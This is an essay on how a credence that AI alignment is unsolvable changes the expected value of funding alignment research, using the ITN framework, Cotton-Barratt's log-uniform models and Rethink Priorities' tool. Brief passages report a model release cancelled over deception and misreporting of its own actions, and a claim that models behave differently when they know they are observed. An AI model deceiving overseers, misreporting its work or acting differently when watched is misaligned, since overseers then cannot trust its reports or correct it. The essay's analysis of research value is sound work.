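# How a chance that AI alignment is unsolvable changes the value of working on it

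## What a chance of unsolvability has to do with the value of research

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act according to human intentions or values. It became a research field because many people expect AI to surpass human ability in all areas, and a system that capable with the wrong aims could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Companies, foundations and governments fund the research, and each has to judge how much good another grant or hire would do. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy pointed out that all of this work assumes a solution exists, and that nobody had rigorously shown that one does.

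A funder can take that objection seriously without accepting it. Let u be a person's credence, or degree of belief from 0 to 1, that alignment is unsolvable, meaning that no amount of research would achieve it. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that alignment is impossible has u = 0.3. Working out how a given u should change an estimate of the value of research is partly simple arithmetic and partly much harder.

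### Unsolvable by what standard

People who call alignment unsolvable use different standards for what counts as a solution. Yampolskiy defines the control problem as how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He holds that there is no partial safety when extinction is at stake. He concludes that the best anyone can hope for is "Safer AI", which he therefore counts as a failure to solve the problem.

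Großmann (2026) makes a more limited claim than his title, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, suggests. He grants that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions, but denies that anyone can guarantee alignment across open-ended deployment, meaning in whatever situations a released system meets. Part of his case rests on a result in the theory of computation by Ayushi Agarwal, which concerns deciding whether a system has some non-trivial alignment property over every possible input. For feed-forward neural networks this task is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. For systems that can run any program it is undecidable, so no procedure always gives the right answer. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results about checking. A system could be aligned even though nobody can certify it, and some restricted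 systems may be easy to certify. He also worries that a very small failure rate still produces many failures when people use a system millions of times.

A value for u therefore means little unless the person giving it says what counts as solving alignment. Someone can consistently be nearly certain that no one can supply a universal guarantee and also nearly certain that someone can build a system safe enough to avoid catastrophe. The relevant standard for the value of research is avoiding catastrophe, unless one agrees with Yampolskiy that only complete safety would achieve that.

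Alignment could also have a solution that nobody finds before it is needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, wrote in a passage Yampolskiy quotes that the more likely trouble is a problem "solvable but no one will get around to solving it in time". *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current understanding or methods. That forecast is about the present state of the field and leaves open what a longer effort might find. If no solution exists, more researchers or more time won't help, so that possibility reduces the value of research by a fixed proportion. If a solution exists but might be found too late, more money or time can change the outcome, and the risk of lateness may even be a reason to spend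 more. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is describing this second situation when he writes, in a remark quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that "risk is very elastic to how much people try".

### The value of one more dollar

The expected value of an action is the sum of the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives saved. Funders mostly care about marginal value, the expected benefit of one more unit of money or labour given what others already contribute, because no single grant funds the whole field.

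A common way to estimate marginal value splits it into three factors. Holden Karnofsky developed the approach around 2013 at the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Owen Cotton-Barratt put it into quantitative form in late 2014, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*. The factors are:

- scale: good done per share of the problem solved
- tractability: share of the problem solved per proportional increase in resources
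- neglectedness: proportional increase in resources per extra dollar

When the factors are multiplied together, the middle units cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours calls tractability "solvability" and measures it as the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling the effort would solve. The name could mislead here, because a low score can mean that a problem is difficult rather than unsolvable.

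Some invented numbers show how the factors combine. Suppose that solving alignment completely would lower the probability of extinction by 10 percentage points, that the world spends $100 million a year on it, and that doubling this would solve 10% of the problem. An extra $1 million raises spending by 1%. If returns are roughly proportional over so small a step, it solves 0.1% of the problem and lowers the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. (With logarithmic returns, which 80,000 Hours thinks the most likely pattern, the same million solves about 0.14%.)

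### The (1 − u) rule

Research often offers some chance of a complete answer instead of steady partial progress. 80,000 Hours handles this by averaging: a 10% chance of solving a whole problem gets the same score as a certain 10% reduction. Tractability is then already an average over the ways things might turn out, and one of those ways is that no solution exists. Write T for tractability on the supposition that alignment is solvable. If research achieves nothing when it is unsolvable, expected tractability is

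(1 − u) × T + u × 0 = (1 − u) × T.

Scale and neglectedness do not change, so the marginal value of research is its value in the solvable case multiplied by (1 − u). 80,000 Hours does not state this rule, but it follows from the averaging. The table's third column applies the rule to the invented example above. The last column converts the loss into points on 80,000 Hours' scoring scale, where two points represent a factor of ten.

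| u | Share of value left | Reduction in extinction probability from $1 million | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 in 100,000 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 in 100,000 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 in 100,000 | 4 |

Raising u from 0.1 to 0.5 takes a person from thinking alignment very probably solvable to thinking it a coin toss, but it cuts the value of research by a factor of only 1.8. Raising u from 0.5 to 0.99 cuts it by a factor of 50. Ordinary doubt about solvability therefore matters little by the standards of this kind of estimate. The rows of 80,000 Hours' scoring tables are two points apart, and a u of 0.5 lowers a score by less than a third of that gap. Near-certainty that alignment is unsolvable matters much more, but the rule is also harder to use there. Moving from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the value of research,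 and probably no one can tell those two credences apart by introspection.

When applying the rule, it is easy to count the chance of unsolvability twice. An estimate that doubling the field's resources has a 10% chance of solving alignment may already allow for unsolvability, and multiplying it by (1 − u) would then discount for it again. The formula also gives research zero value if alignment is unsolvable, which may be too low. Großmann thinks alignment is unsolvable in his sense, but still says that much alignment research gives useful insight into how models fail. Suppose such by-products are worth 1% of what the research would be worth if a solution existed. Including them raises the total value by only 1% at u = 0.5, but nearly doubles it at u = 0.99, where about half the total then comes from by-products.

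### What people believe

Few people publish a number for u. *Alignment Risk*, a personal web page last updated in January 2025, puts 40% confidence on the thesis that creating an aligned superintelligence is impossible. It calls the technical challenges immense but leaves open whether they are fundamental. Under the rule, a u of 40% leaves research with 60% of its value. The page illustrates the kind of number the rule needs, but one person's estimate doesn't show what experts think.

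When researchers publish a number, it is usually a probability of disaster, which is not a substitute for u. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. A figure like that can include the chance that no solution exists, that one comes too late, or that a developer ignores it. Anthropic addressed solvability more directly in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which describes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In the pessimistic one, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem" and the right response is not to develop or deploy very advanced AI.

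Yampolskiy wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had published a proof or even a rigorous argument that the control problem may be solvable "even in principle, much less in practice", and he went on to argue that it is not solvable. The first claim does not establish the second, since a problem can have a solution that nobody has proved exists. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky argues that a declaration of impossibility covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample refutes it. Formal work on impossibility has grown since. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) lists several results, including one that no method of combining people's preferences meets a set of natural fairness and independence conditions under realistic constraints on learning.

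Meanwhile, some researchers who work on current models grew more hopeful. In January 2026 Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, published *Alignment is not solved*, whose subtitle adds that it increasingly looks solvable. His main evidence came from automated audits, in which one AI system tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the result. Anthropic's models improved markedly on these audits between May and November 2025, and fairly simple changes to training reduced one class of misbehaviour to essentially zero. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research, went further, arguing in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that AI systems are already coming to do what their users intend. Transformer reported that he had quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

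Leike is optimistic, but he describes present work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce, and he calls the alignment of superintelligence an unsolved problem. His plan is to build an automated researcher as good as humans at alignment research and let it do the rest. He writes that this will succeed if humans could have worked out how to align superintelligence themselves, and u measures doubt about that condition. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If that is right, good audit results for today's models should change u rather little.

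In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it had regressed on deception and on asking for authorisation (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*). The faults were fairly mundane, such as misreporting which actions the model had taken. Shortly afterwards, the headline of The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* attributed that view to Stuart Russell, a prominent AI professor at Berkeley. According to Transformer, Russell had thought in December 2025 that safe and aligned AI was possible, but only with regulation. Public debate of this kind provides little to calculate with, since "might be impossible" is compatible with any u above zero.

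### What the rule leaves out

Even with an agreed u, multiplying by (1 − u) would settle less than it seems to, partly because it adjusts the value of research but not of the other things a funder could support. If alignment is impossible, preventing anyone from building superintelligence may be the only thing that works, so a higher u can lower the value of research while raising the value of governance or a halt. Großmann similarly wants resources to go now into reducing harm from AI and making institutions more resilient, since waiting for a solution that may never come would delay both.

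The rule also treats u as independent of the other inputs, but people's estimates of them change together. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Evidence that alignment is going well would presumably lower his u too, which raises the value of research, but it has also shrunk the danger that research could remove. At the midpoints of his ranges, that danger falls by a factor of about seven, which reduces the value of research as much as raising u from 0 to 0.86 would. Garriga-Alonso's resignation makes sense on these terms, because research has little marginal value if alignment is either impossible or going to be achieved anyway.

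Research might also settle whether alignment is solvable. Yampolskiy notes that computer scientists normally check whether a problem belongs to a class of unsolvable ones before investing in it. A convincing answer either way could redirect a great deal of money, but the rule leaves out the value of information, which is the gain from learning the answer before choosing what to fund. Experiments may not supply that answer. In a *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that models are now so aware of being observed that future tests will reveal almost nothing new about how they would behave without human constraints.

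Finally, u should change as the work goes on. Years of effort without a solution are some evidence that none exists, but they would also be expected if the problem were merely hard, and how much someone should update depends on what they expected beforehand. Leike reports that his team spent a good part of 2025 on supervising AI in difficult tasks with no clear-cut right answer, and made little headway. His best guess is that the tasks they had labels for do not benefit from reasoning, so their techniques had nothing to improve. A reader with a higher u could take the same year as slight evidence that alignment is unsolvable.

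## A 2014 formula for research problems of unknown difficulty

The (1 − u) rule scales an existing estimate of tractability. Such an estimate is hard to make for an unsolved problem, because there is no record of how much work a solution takes. In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to make one. He gave examples of problems whose difficulty nobody can guess even to the nearest power of ten, including an economical fusion reactor, the Goldbach conjecture, machine superintelligence, and a concrete written description of human values. His formula accounts separately for how hard a problem is and whether it has a solution at all, and these two kinds of doubt have very different effects.

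### The box model

Cotton-Barratt makes the simplifying assumption that every problem has a difficulty D, the total spending needed to solve it completely, and that spending any less achieves nothing. But because nobody knows D beforehand, the estimated chance of success rises smoothly with spending.

The model is for one-off problems with no good comparison class, and research questions are the main example. Proofreading a long book is different, since a few pages show roughly how much work the rest will take. He says, roughly, that you don't know a problem's order of magnitude if, for every X, you give at most a 30% chance that D lies between X and 10X. Your beliefs must then spread over more than three powers of ten.

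On a logarithmic scale such beliefs look like a low, wide hump. Cotton-Barratt replaces the hump with a rectangle, or box. It runs from x, the least effort that could plausibly solve the problem, to y, the most it could plausibly need. Within the box every doubling of total effort is equally likely to bring the solution, which is why the model is called log-uniform. Real beliefs are never exactly flat, but in his illustration the box is never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is the share of the box already covered:

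chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a solution could cost anything from $10 million to $100 billion. The first $1 billion covers half of that range on a logarithmic scale, so it has a 50% chance of being enough. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion adds 7.5 percentage points, the same as going from $20 million to $40 million.

The chance that one more dollar solves the problem is the slope of this curve, 1/(z × ln(y/x)). Estimated before any work begins, the chance that an extra $1 million on top of $1 billion brings success is about 1 in 9,200. If the field has already spent the $1 billion and failed, D must be larger than z, so Cotton-Barratt rules out the lower values of D and scales up the probabilities of the rest. The slope becomes 1/(z × ln(y/z)), and the chance doubles to about 1 in 4,600.

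### The Pareto model

Cotton-Barratt notes that complete ignorance of a problem's scale calls for a different prior, one with no built-in scale. Updating that prior after z units of effort have failed produces a Pareto distribution, in which the next unit succeeds with probability α/z. Here α determines how quickly the chance of very large difficulties tails off. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen had already proposed a Pareto distribution for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to MIRI's *New Paper*, they were predicting when people would have a clear idea of how much progress AGI still required, which might come well before AGI itself.

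When α is about 0.22, the Pareto model and a box that ends at 100 times the effort so far give the next dollar about the same chance of solving the problem. At 100 times the effort, however, success is certain under the box model but only 63% likely under the Pareto model. The Pareto chance keeps climbing towards 100% as effort grows without limit, so a person who adopts that model has set u to zero, perhaps without noticing. Cotton-Barratt himself wrote that the distribution implies the problem is "certainly solvable", but that some problems will turn out to be impossible.

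A box that holds all of the probability has the same flaw. In a comment on the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* on the discussion site LessWrong, a reader asked how long one should expect to practise a levitation spell from Harry Potter before it worked. Cotton-Barratt, the model's author, replied that he should have mentioned the assumption that the task is possible. If it is possible with probability p, he wrote, the value of working on it is "exactly p times" its value to someone who was sure that it is possible. This is the (1 − u) rule, with p equal to 1 − u.

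### From a chance of success to a value per dollar

In a follow-up essay, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) uses these chances to estimate the value of spending more on research. The model assumes that a solution yields a benefit B every year from the day it arrives, and that an extra dollar of research makes it arrive slightly sooner.

Suppose other funders spend R dollars a year and don't react to the extra dollar. If the solution comes in a year when they are spending R, the dollar brings it forward by 1/R of a year, which is worth B/R. The solution may not come this year, so we also need the chance that it comes in any given year. If spending grows at a rate f, total effort grows at the same rate and takes about ln(y/z)/f years to get from z to y. Let p be the chance of success by then. The box model spreads p evenly over those years,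 so the chance of success in any one year is p × f/ln(y/z).

A dollar spent now also gains less if the solution comes later, because by then the field is spending faster and a dollar saves less time. The gain B/R shrinks by a factor of 1 + f each year, and adding up the whole series gives about 1/f times its first term. Multiplying this sum by the yearly chance makes f cancel:

value of an extra dollar = pB / (R × ln(y/z))

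(The approximation leaves out a factor of 1 − z/y, which is 0.99 when y is 100 times z.) The three factors from the standard framework reappear here, with B as scale, 1/R as neglectedness, and p/ln(y/z) as tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce them, and he took the match as some evidence that the framework is robust.

Cotton-Barratt's worked example is nuclear fusion. He guesses that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total effort reaches 100 times its present level. At $5 billion a year, the field spends one dollar in about six thousandths of a second, and having fusion that much sooner would be worth $200. Tractability is 0.5 divided by ln(100), or about 0.11. Multiplying $200 by 0.11 gives about $22 of benefit to society for each dollar spent. He considers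 that high enough to suggest serious underinvestment and to justify a more careful calculation. He thinks his modelling assumptions usually put the estimate off by no more than a factor of two or three, not counting errors in the guesses.

A solution also frees money that the field would otherwise have kept spending, which he counts in a separate term. If fusion funding grows at the interest rate and the freed money is worth 80% as much as one's own, this term adds only about 9 cents to the $22.

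### Why difficulty matters less than solvability

The formula multiplies by p and divides by the logarithm of difficulty. If the fusion estimate had put the 50% chance at 10 times present effort instead of 100, research would have returned $43 per dollar. At a million times present effort, it would have returned $7. A 100,000-fold disagreement about difficulty changes the value of research by a factor of six. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.01 in the original estimate changes it by a factor of 50, to 43 cents. If p were below about 2.3%, fusion research would return less than it cost.

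Cotton-Barratt draws the same contrast. If a problem might be soluble and might be easy, he finds it hard for the logarithm to change the answer by more than a factor of about ten. His example of a problem that is probably impossible is a perpetual motion machine, where a very small p "will kill the tractability". He treats sending people to other stars separately, because it is possible as far as anyone knows but too hard for anyone to do soon. He adds a correction factor for such cases, since present effort may not even have reached the left-hand edge of the box.

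The next table takes the comparison further than his essays do. It starts with a problem that is certainly solvable within 100 times the effort so far, and shows how much harder that problem would have to be to lose as much value as a given u would remove.

| u | Value of research divided by | Effort at the end of the box, as a multiple of effort so far, for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
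| 0.1 | 1.1 | 170 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10²⁰ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10²⁰⁰ |

When u is moderate, doubt about whether alignment is solvable lowers the value of research about as much as doubt about how hard it is. A 50% chance that alignment is unsolvable lowers the value as much as raising the most effort it could take from 100 to 10,000 times the effort so far. When u is high, it lowers the value far more than any realistic difficulty would.

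The term p is the chance that the problem can be solved with effort of no more than y, so it can be smaller than 1 − u. A p of 0.5 could come from someone who is sure a solution exists but thinks it may well need more than y, or from someone who thinks the problem is either impossible or solvable within y. The next dollar has the same value to both of them, but they would disagree about what to do if effort reached y without success.

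The formula can also be used to estimate how big a field should be. For a single funder, Cotton-Barratt finds that the best total to have spent so far is kB/i, where k is tractability, B is the solution's yearly benefit and i is the real interest rate. With i at 3% and at least an even chance of success within 1,000 times the present effort, the total should be about 2B. Since k is proportional to p, halving the chance that a solution exists roughly halves the justified total. A u of 0.5 therefore justifies about half as much spending as a u of 0, so a field that is already at half its ideal size for u = 0 has no reason to shrink.

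### Adding a deadline

A method for aligning superintelligence may be worthless if it arrives after the superintelligence does, whereas a fusion reactor that arrives ten years late is still worth having. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) adapts the model to this case by measuring the chance that extra work solves the problem in time, rather than the value of solving it sooner. That chance is proportional to 1/r, where r is the total effort the field will have made by the time a solution is needed. Difficulty again matters little. If one problem's difficulty might span six powers of ten and another's only three, their relative value changes by no more than a factor of two.

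Combining the deadline with u separates the chance that alignment is unsolvable in principle from the chance that it is solvable but not solved in time. This combination extends Cotton-Barratt's model, and the figures here are invented. Suppose the credence that alignment is solvable is now 0.8, that a solution could need up to 1,000 times the effort so far, and that the field will manage 10 times the effort so far before the deadline. Ten is a third of the way from 1 to 1,000 on a logarithmic scale, so the chance of success in time is a third of 0.8, or 27%. There is a 53% chance that a solution exists but comes too late and a 20% chance that none exists. Doubling the field's eventual total effort would move 8 percentage points from the 53% to the chance of success.

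Another person might also expect failure with 73% probability, but only because they think alignment is 73% likely to be impossible. If it is possible, they are sure the field will solve it in time on its present budget, so they should expect no benefit from doubling the budget. Two people who agree on the overall chance of failure can therefore disagree about the value of more research.

### Learning from failed effort

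Cotton-Barratt told a LessWrong reader that if a problem may be impossible, updating on failure "works out fairly simply" in the box model. He offered to do an example, but his essays don't contain one. The calculation below extends his model to cover this case.

Let s be the credence, before any work, that the problem is solvable, and let F be the share of the box that the field has searched without success. There are two ways to have found nothing. Either the problem is unsolvable, with probability 1 − s, or it is solvable and the answer lies in the unsearched part, with probability s(1 − F). Together these come to 1 − sF, so by Bayes' rule

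updated solvability = s(1 − F) / (1 − sF)

If s is 0.8 and the field has searched half the box without success, the probability that the problem is solvable falls to 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and u rises from 0.2 to 0.33.

Psychologists had studied the same calculation in another setting. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) imagine a letter that is 80% likely to be in a desk with eight drawers. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has dropped to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. Both changes are correct, because each empty drawer is evidence that the letter isn't in the desk and also leaves fewer drawers to search.

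The chances change quite differently for a searcher who starts out certain. In one of the paper's examples, Sherlock Holmes is sure that a pearl is hidden in one of six plaster busts. Each bust he breaks without finding the pearl raises the chance that it is in the next one, until the chance reaches 100% at the last. If he had started out only 50% sure that the pearl was in any of the busts, the chance at the last one would have been 1 in 7.

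The box behaves the same way. The chance that the next small slice of it contains the answer is the size of the slice multiplied by s/(1 − sF). If s is 1, this multiplier is 1/(1 − F), which grows without limit as F approaches 1. If s is less than 1, the multiplier can never exceed s/(1 − s), the initial odds that the problem is solvable, which is 4 when s = 0.8.

| Share of box searched | Credence that it is solvable, starting from 0.8 | Chance that the next tenth of the box succeeds | The same chance if solvability is certain |
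|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 8% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 13% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 29% | 100% |

Someone who leaves u out of the model will thus be most confident of imminent success when the evidence of impossibility is strongest. The rising chances in the third column are also less encouraging than they look, because each tenth of the box costs more than the last. In the box from $10 million to $100 billion, the first tenth costs about $15 million and the sixth about $1.5 billion. The sixth has a better chance of success, but its chance per dollar is about 60 times lower.

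These numbers can help interpret a disappointing year like the one Leike's team had with difficult tasks. If a person starts at the left edge of a box that spans a factor of 1,000, and the field's total effort grows by 30% in a year, that year covers about 4% of the box. Failure should then lower a solvability of 0.8 to about 0.79. If AI labour multiplied total effort tenfold in a year, failure would lower the same 0.8 to 0.73.

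The result depends heavily on the range of costs an observer first thought possible. Suppose a field has spent $1 billion without success, and two observers both began with s = 0.8. The one who thought a solution would cost between $10 million and $10 billion should lower s to 0.57, while the one who thought it would cost at least $1 billion should keep s at 0.8. Tom Davidson found a similar pattern in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, which forecasts AGI for the funder Open Philanthropy. In his framework, a forecaster who gave AGI a 1 in 2 chance in the first year of research should, after 64 years of failure, give it a 1 in 66 chance in the next year. One who began at 1 in 300 should move only to 1 in 364. His final estimate averages several approaches, including some weight on AGI being impossible, and gives less weight to any approach under which AGI should already have arrived.

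A funder can't decide when to stop from falling credence alone. Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, analyse the case of a researcher with many possible projects, at most one of which works. Their formula for the researcher's updated belief is the same as the one above. The projects range from cheap to arbitrarily expensive, and the researcher tries the cheap ones first. They prove that if the search is worth starting, it is never worth abandoning before it succeeds. Suppose the researcher planned to stop after a project that was only just worth its cost. If that project failed, each remaining project would become more likely to succeed, so the next one, which costs barely more, would be worth trying. If the innovation is impossible, the search continues forever, although spending falls towards zero.

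Benkert and Letina contrast their model with what economists call bandit models, in which the researcher has a single project that is either good or bad. Every failure is evidence that the project is bad, and eventually the researcher gives up. Alignment research could resemble either case. Ruling out one of many separate approaches makes each of the others more likely to work, as long as one of them might work. If all the approaches share an assumption, such as that humans can check what a superintelligence is doing, repeated failure looks more like evidence that a single project is bad. They conclude that outsiders should be cautious about telling researchers to give up. However, the researcher in their model has no deadline, and a researcher who never stops may still need only a very small budget.

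Cotton-Barratt thought that a decision made today hardly requires any of this. He advised estimating the chance of impossibility from everything known now and using that. This seems right for a single grant. The updating formula is more useful for planning, because it gives a funder some idea in advance of how much failure should change their mind.

### Do most problems fall within a hundredfold range?

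In 2022 Thomas Kwa used logarithmic returns to argue that tractability varies much less than people assume. Kwa imagines one person saying that cause A is 300 times larger in scale than cause B, and another replying that A might be 100 times less tractable. Kwa thinks the reply is a very strong claim, even though it sounds modest.

The argument's baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times more tractable would almost certainly be solved by the next doubling, and such problems are rare. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for a 10% chance. Kwa expects most problems that are solvable in theory to do better than that. For example, with 1,000 times the resources, humanity would have a much better than 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis.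 Most problems worth considering should therefore be within a factor of ten of the baseline in either direction, a 100-fold range.

The box model supports this for problems that certainly have solutions. The chance per doubling would fall to 1% only if the box extended to about 10³⁰ times the effort so far.

Kwa exempts problems that might not be solvable even in theory, so the 100-fold range applies to T, a problem's tractability if it has a solution. Multiplying T by (1 − u) shows how large u can be before the result falls below that range. If alignment is a baseline problem when solvable, a u of 0.5 lowers its chance per doubling from 10% to 5%, which is well within the range. A u of 0.9 lowers it to 1%, the bottom of the range, and a u of 0.99 lowers it to 0.1%, well below. For a harder problem with a T of 2%, any u above 0.5 puts the result below the range.

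The claim therefore holds under ordinary doubt about solvability but fails when alignment is almost certainly unsolvable. The arithmetic can also test the view that alignment is hopeless. Someone who says alignment is 100 times less tractable than a baseline problem, only because it may be impossible, must believe that u is 0.99. They could reach the same figure with a u of 0.9 if they also thought alignment was ten times harder than the baseline if solvable, but they would have to defend both numbers.

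Kwa makes another exception for problems that nobody knows how to attack, such as teleportation. Even if the laws of physics allow it, nobody can tell from current physics where to begin. Some pessimism about alignment probably also comes from not knowing where to begin. This makes the next doubling less valuable but doesn't imply a high u, and a single new idea could change it.

### Weak points

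The threshold D is the least realistic part of the model for alignment. Research that falls short of a complete solution could still make a catastrophe less likely, unless one agrees with Yampolskiy that there is no partial safety. Cotton-Barratt accepted that all-or-nothing success is "not always a good model" and discussed fields made of many separate problems in another essay. In such a field, u is not a single number, because some problems could be impossible and others easy. Counting solved problems can also mislead. In his first essay, Cotton-Barratt warns that nearly all of the difficulty may lie in one sub-question, in which case progress on the others helps very little. Optimists and pessimists about alignment could agree that audits of current models have improved but disagree about whether those audits address that sub-question.

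The model also assumes that a dollar is equally useful whoever spends it and on whatever approach, although doubling a field's budget rarely gets it twice as many researchers of the same quality. Cotton-Barratt expected that allowing for such differences would not change the results much. The effect may be larger than he expected if a few people or ideas account for most of the progress.

Updating on failure is valid only if the field would have recognised success. That is a safe assumption for a proof of the Goldbach conjecture but doubtful for alignment, given Großmann's point that a system could be aligned without anyone being able to certify it. Developers might also wrongly declare success, an error the model does not include.

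Logarithmic returns are a guess for when one knows almost nothing about a problem. Cotton-Barratt warned that his 2015 models relied quite a bit on this assumption. It fails whenever people know something about a problem's structure. When COVID-19 appeared, raising total vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million would have had no real chance of getting a vaccine to billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have worked. Davidson similarly criticizes priors that ignore everything specific to a problem. Laplace's rule of succession, one such rule, implies that AI researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten.

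Like the (1 − u) rule, the formula leaves out the by-products of research on an unsolvable problem, which matter mainly when p is very low. It also multiplies p by B as if they were unrelated, although people who doubt that alignment is solvable tend to think the danger is larger.

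## Rethink Priorities' model of AI safety projects and the problem of correlated estimates

Models with more inputs than Cotton-Barratt's can treat more related quantities as independent. In November 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a web tool that puts malaria nets, farm animal campaigns and AI safety projects on a single scale. A doubt about solvability would naturally go into the input for the chance that a project has any effect at all. But the tool draws each input independently, so it can't reflect that a person with a high u probably also expects more danger from AI.

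### How the model evaluates an AI project

Hayley Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk about the team's work, splits a project's effect on risk into a few parts:

- the chance that the project changes the risk at all
- the chance that a change is for the better, and by how much
- the chance that it is for the worse, which she calls backfire

The value of the project then depends on how good the future would be if humanity survived, and on the cost.

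The tool simulates the project many times, 150,000 by default, instead of just multiplying averages. In each run, it draws every input from a range the user can set, then randomly selects whether the project works, does nothing or backfires. A 30% chance of failure means that 30% of runs have no benefit, instead of every run having its benefit cut by 30%. The average is the same, but the user can also see how likely the money is to be wasted.

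Most runs record no benefit even when the project does change the risk, because humanity may survive anyway or go extinct regardless. The model also assumes that a project changes the risk for only a few decades, so a few runs supply nearly all the value. By default, the model counts lives over the next thousand years. When users extend that period, the average of 150,000 runs swings between positive and negative, and it takes billions of runs to settle.

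### The default figures

The tool came with two ready-made AI projects. Its estimate for the small one was a reduction in existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss) of between 1 and 55 in a million. The large one was a "megaproject" costing at least $8 billion. According to people who tried the tool, its default settings gave the megaproject a 2.7% chance of having any effect. An effect had a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad, so the overall chance of a good effect was about 1.9%. A bad effect was 30% as large as a good one.

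A commenter on Rethink Priorities' announcement calculated that the megaproject would reduce existential risk over the next century by about 0.6%, for $8 billion to $20 billion. The organisation's written account of the model includes none of these figures, and the 0.6% is hard to reconcile with it. With a 1.9% chance of success, the average reduction would be 0.6% only if success removed about a third of the risk. But the team wrote that they found it implausible that any single project, even a billion-dollar one, would remove a significant portion of the risk from a given threat. Another commenter pointed out that the calculation left out backfires, which would cancel about 13% of the benefit at the default settings.

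It is also unclear whether 0.6% means 0.6 percentage points or 0.6% of the existing risk. A rough calculation supports the second meaning. If the megaproject lowered the chance of extinction by 0.6 percentage points, and survival meant 8 billion people living for another thousand years, it would save between 2,400 and 6,000 years of life per $1,000. One user who ran the default settings got an average of 154 years of healthy life per $1,000. Removing 0.6% of a 5% risk would save 120 to 300 years per $1,000, much closer to that average.

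Whether the default was pessimistic depends on which of the two readings is correct. In a companion report, Rethink Priorities (2023) modelled twelve hypothetical projects costing $100 million each. It judged nine of them at least possible, and on average these reduced existential risk by between 0.002 and 0.072 percentage points per $1 billion. The megaproject is at the top of that range if its 0.6% means percentage points, and at the bottom if it means 0.6% of a 5% risk.

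The team had planned to offer well-supported defaults but could not agree on the numbers, and they told users to put "very little trust" in the settings for individual projects. One commenter asked why the megaproject was more likely to fail than the small project, when a larger budget should make some effect more likely. A team member agreed with the reasoning and said that they would probably update the settings. The 2.7% is best treated as a placeholder, and the team's argument for a low number deserves more attention than the number.

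### Too hard or too easy for money to help

A user objected that $8 billion should buy more than a 3% chance of success. A team member replied that they were "somewhat bearish on the ability of money by itself to solve problems". Alignment looked hard to them, especially given the pace of AI development, so perhaps no amount of money would solve it, but if it was easy, someone would solve it without the extra money. The megaproject could matter only if the difficulty lay in between, and even then developers and governments would have to adopt the solution. The team member added that a random billionaire might find it harder to get expertise and cooperation than AI insiders or the federal government.

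This is a good argument for a lower number, but it does not justify one as low as 2.7%. Suppose there is a 30% chance that alignment is solvable but hard enough to need the money. A 2.7% chance of any effect then means that, even if alignment is in that range, $8 billion has only a 9% chance of making a difference. Difficulty alone would explain the 2.7% only if one were 97.3% sure that alignment is either too hard or too easy. Most of the pessimism must come from doubts about whether the money would be spent well and the results adopted.

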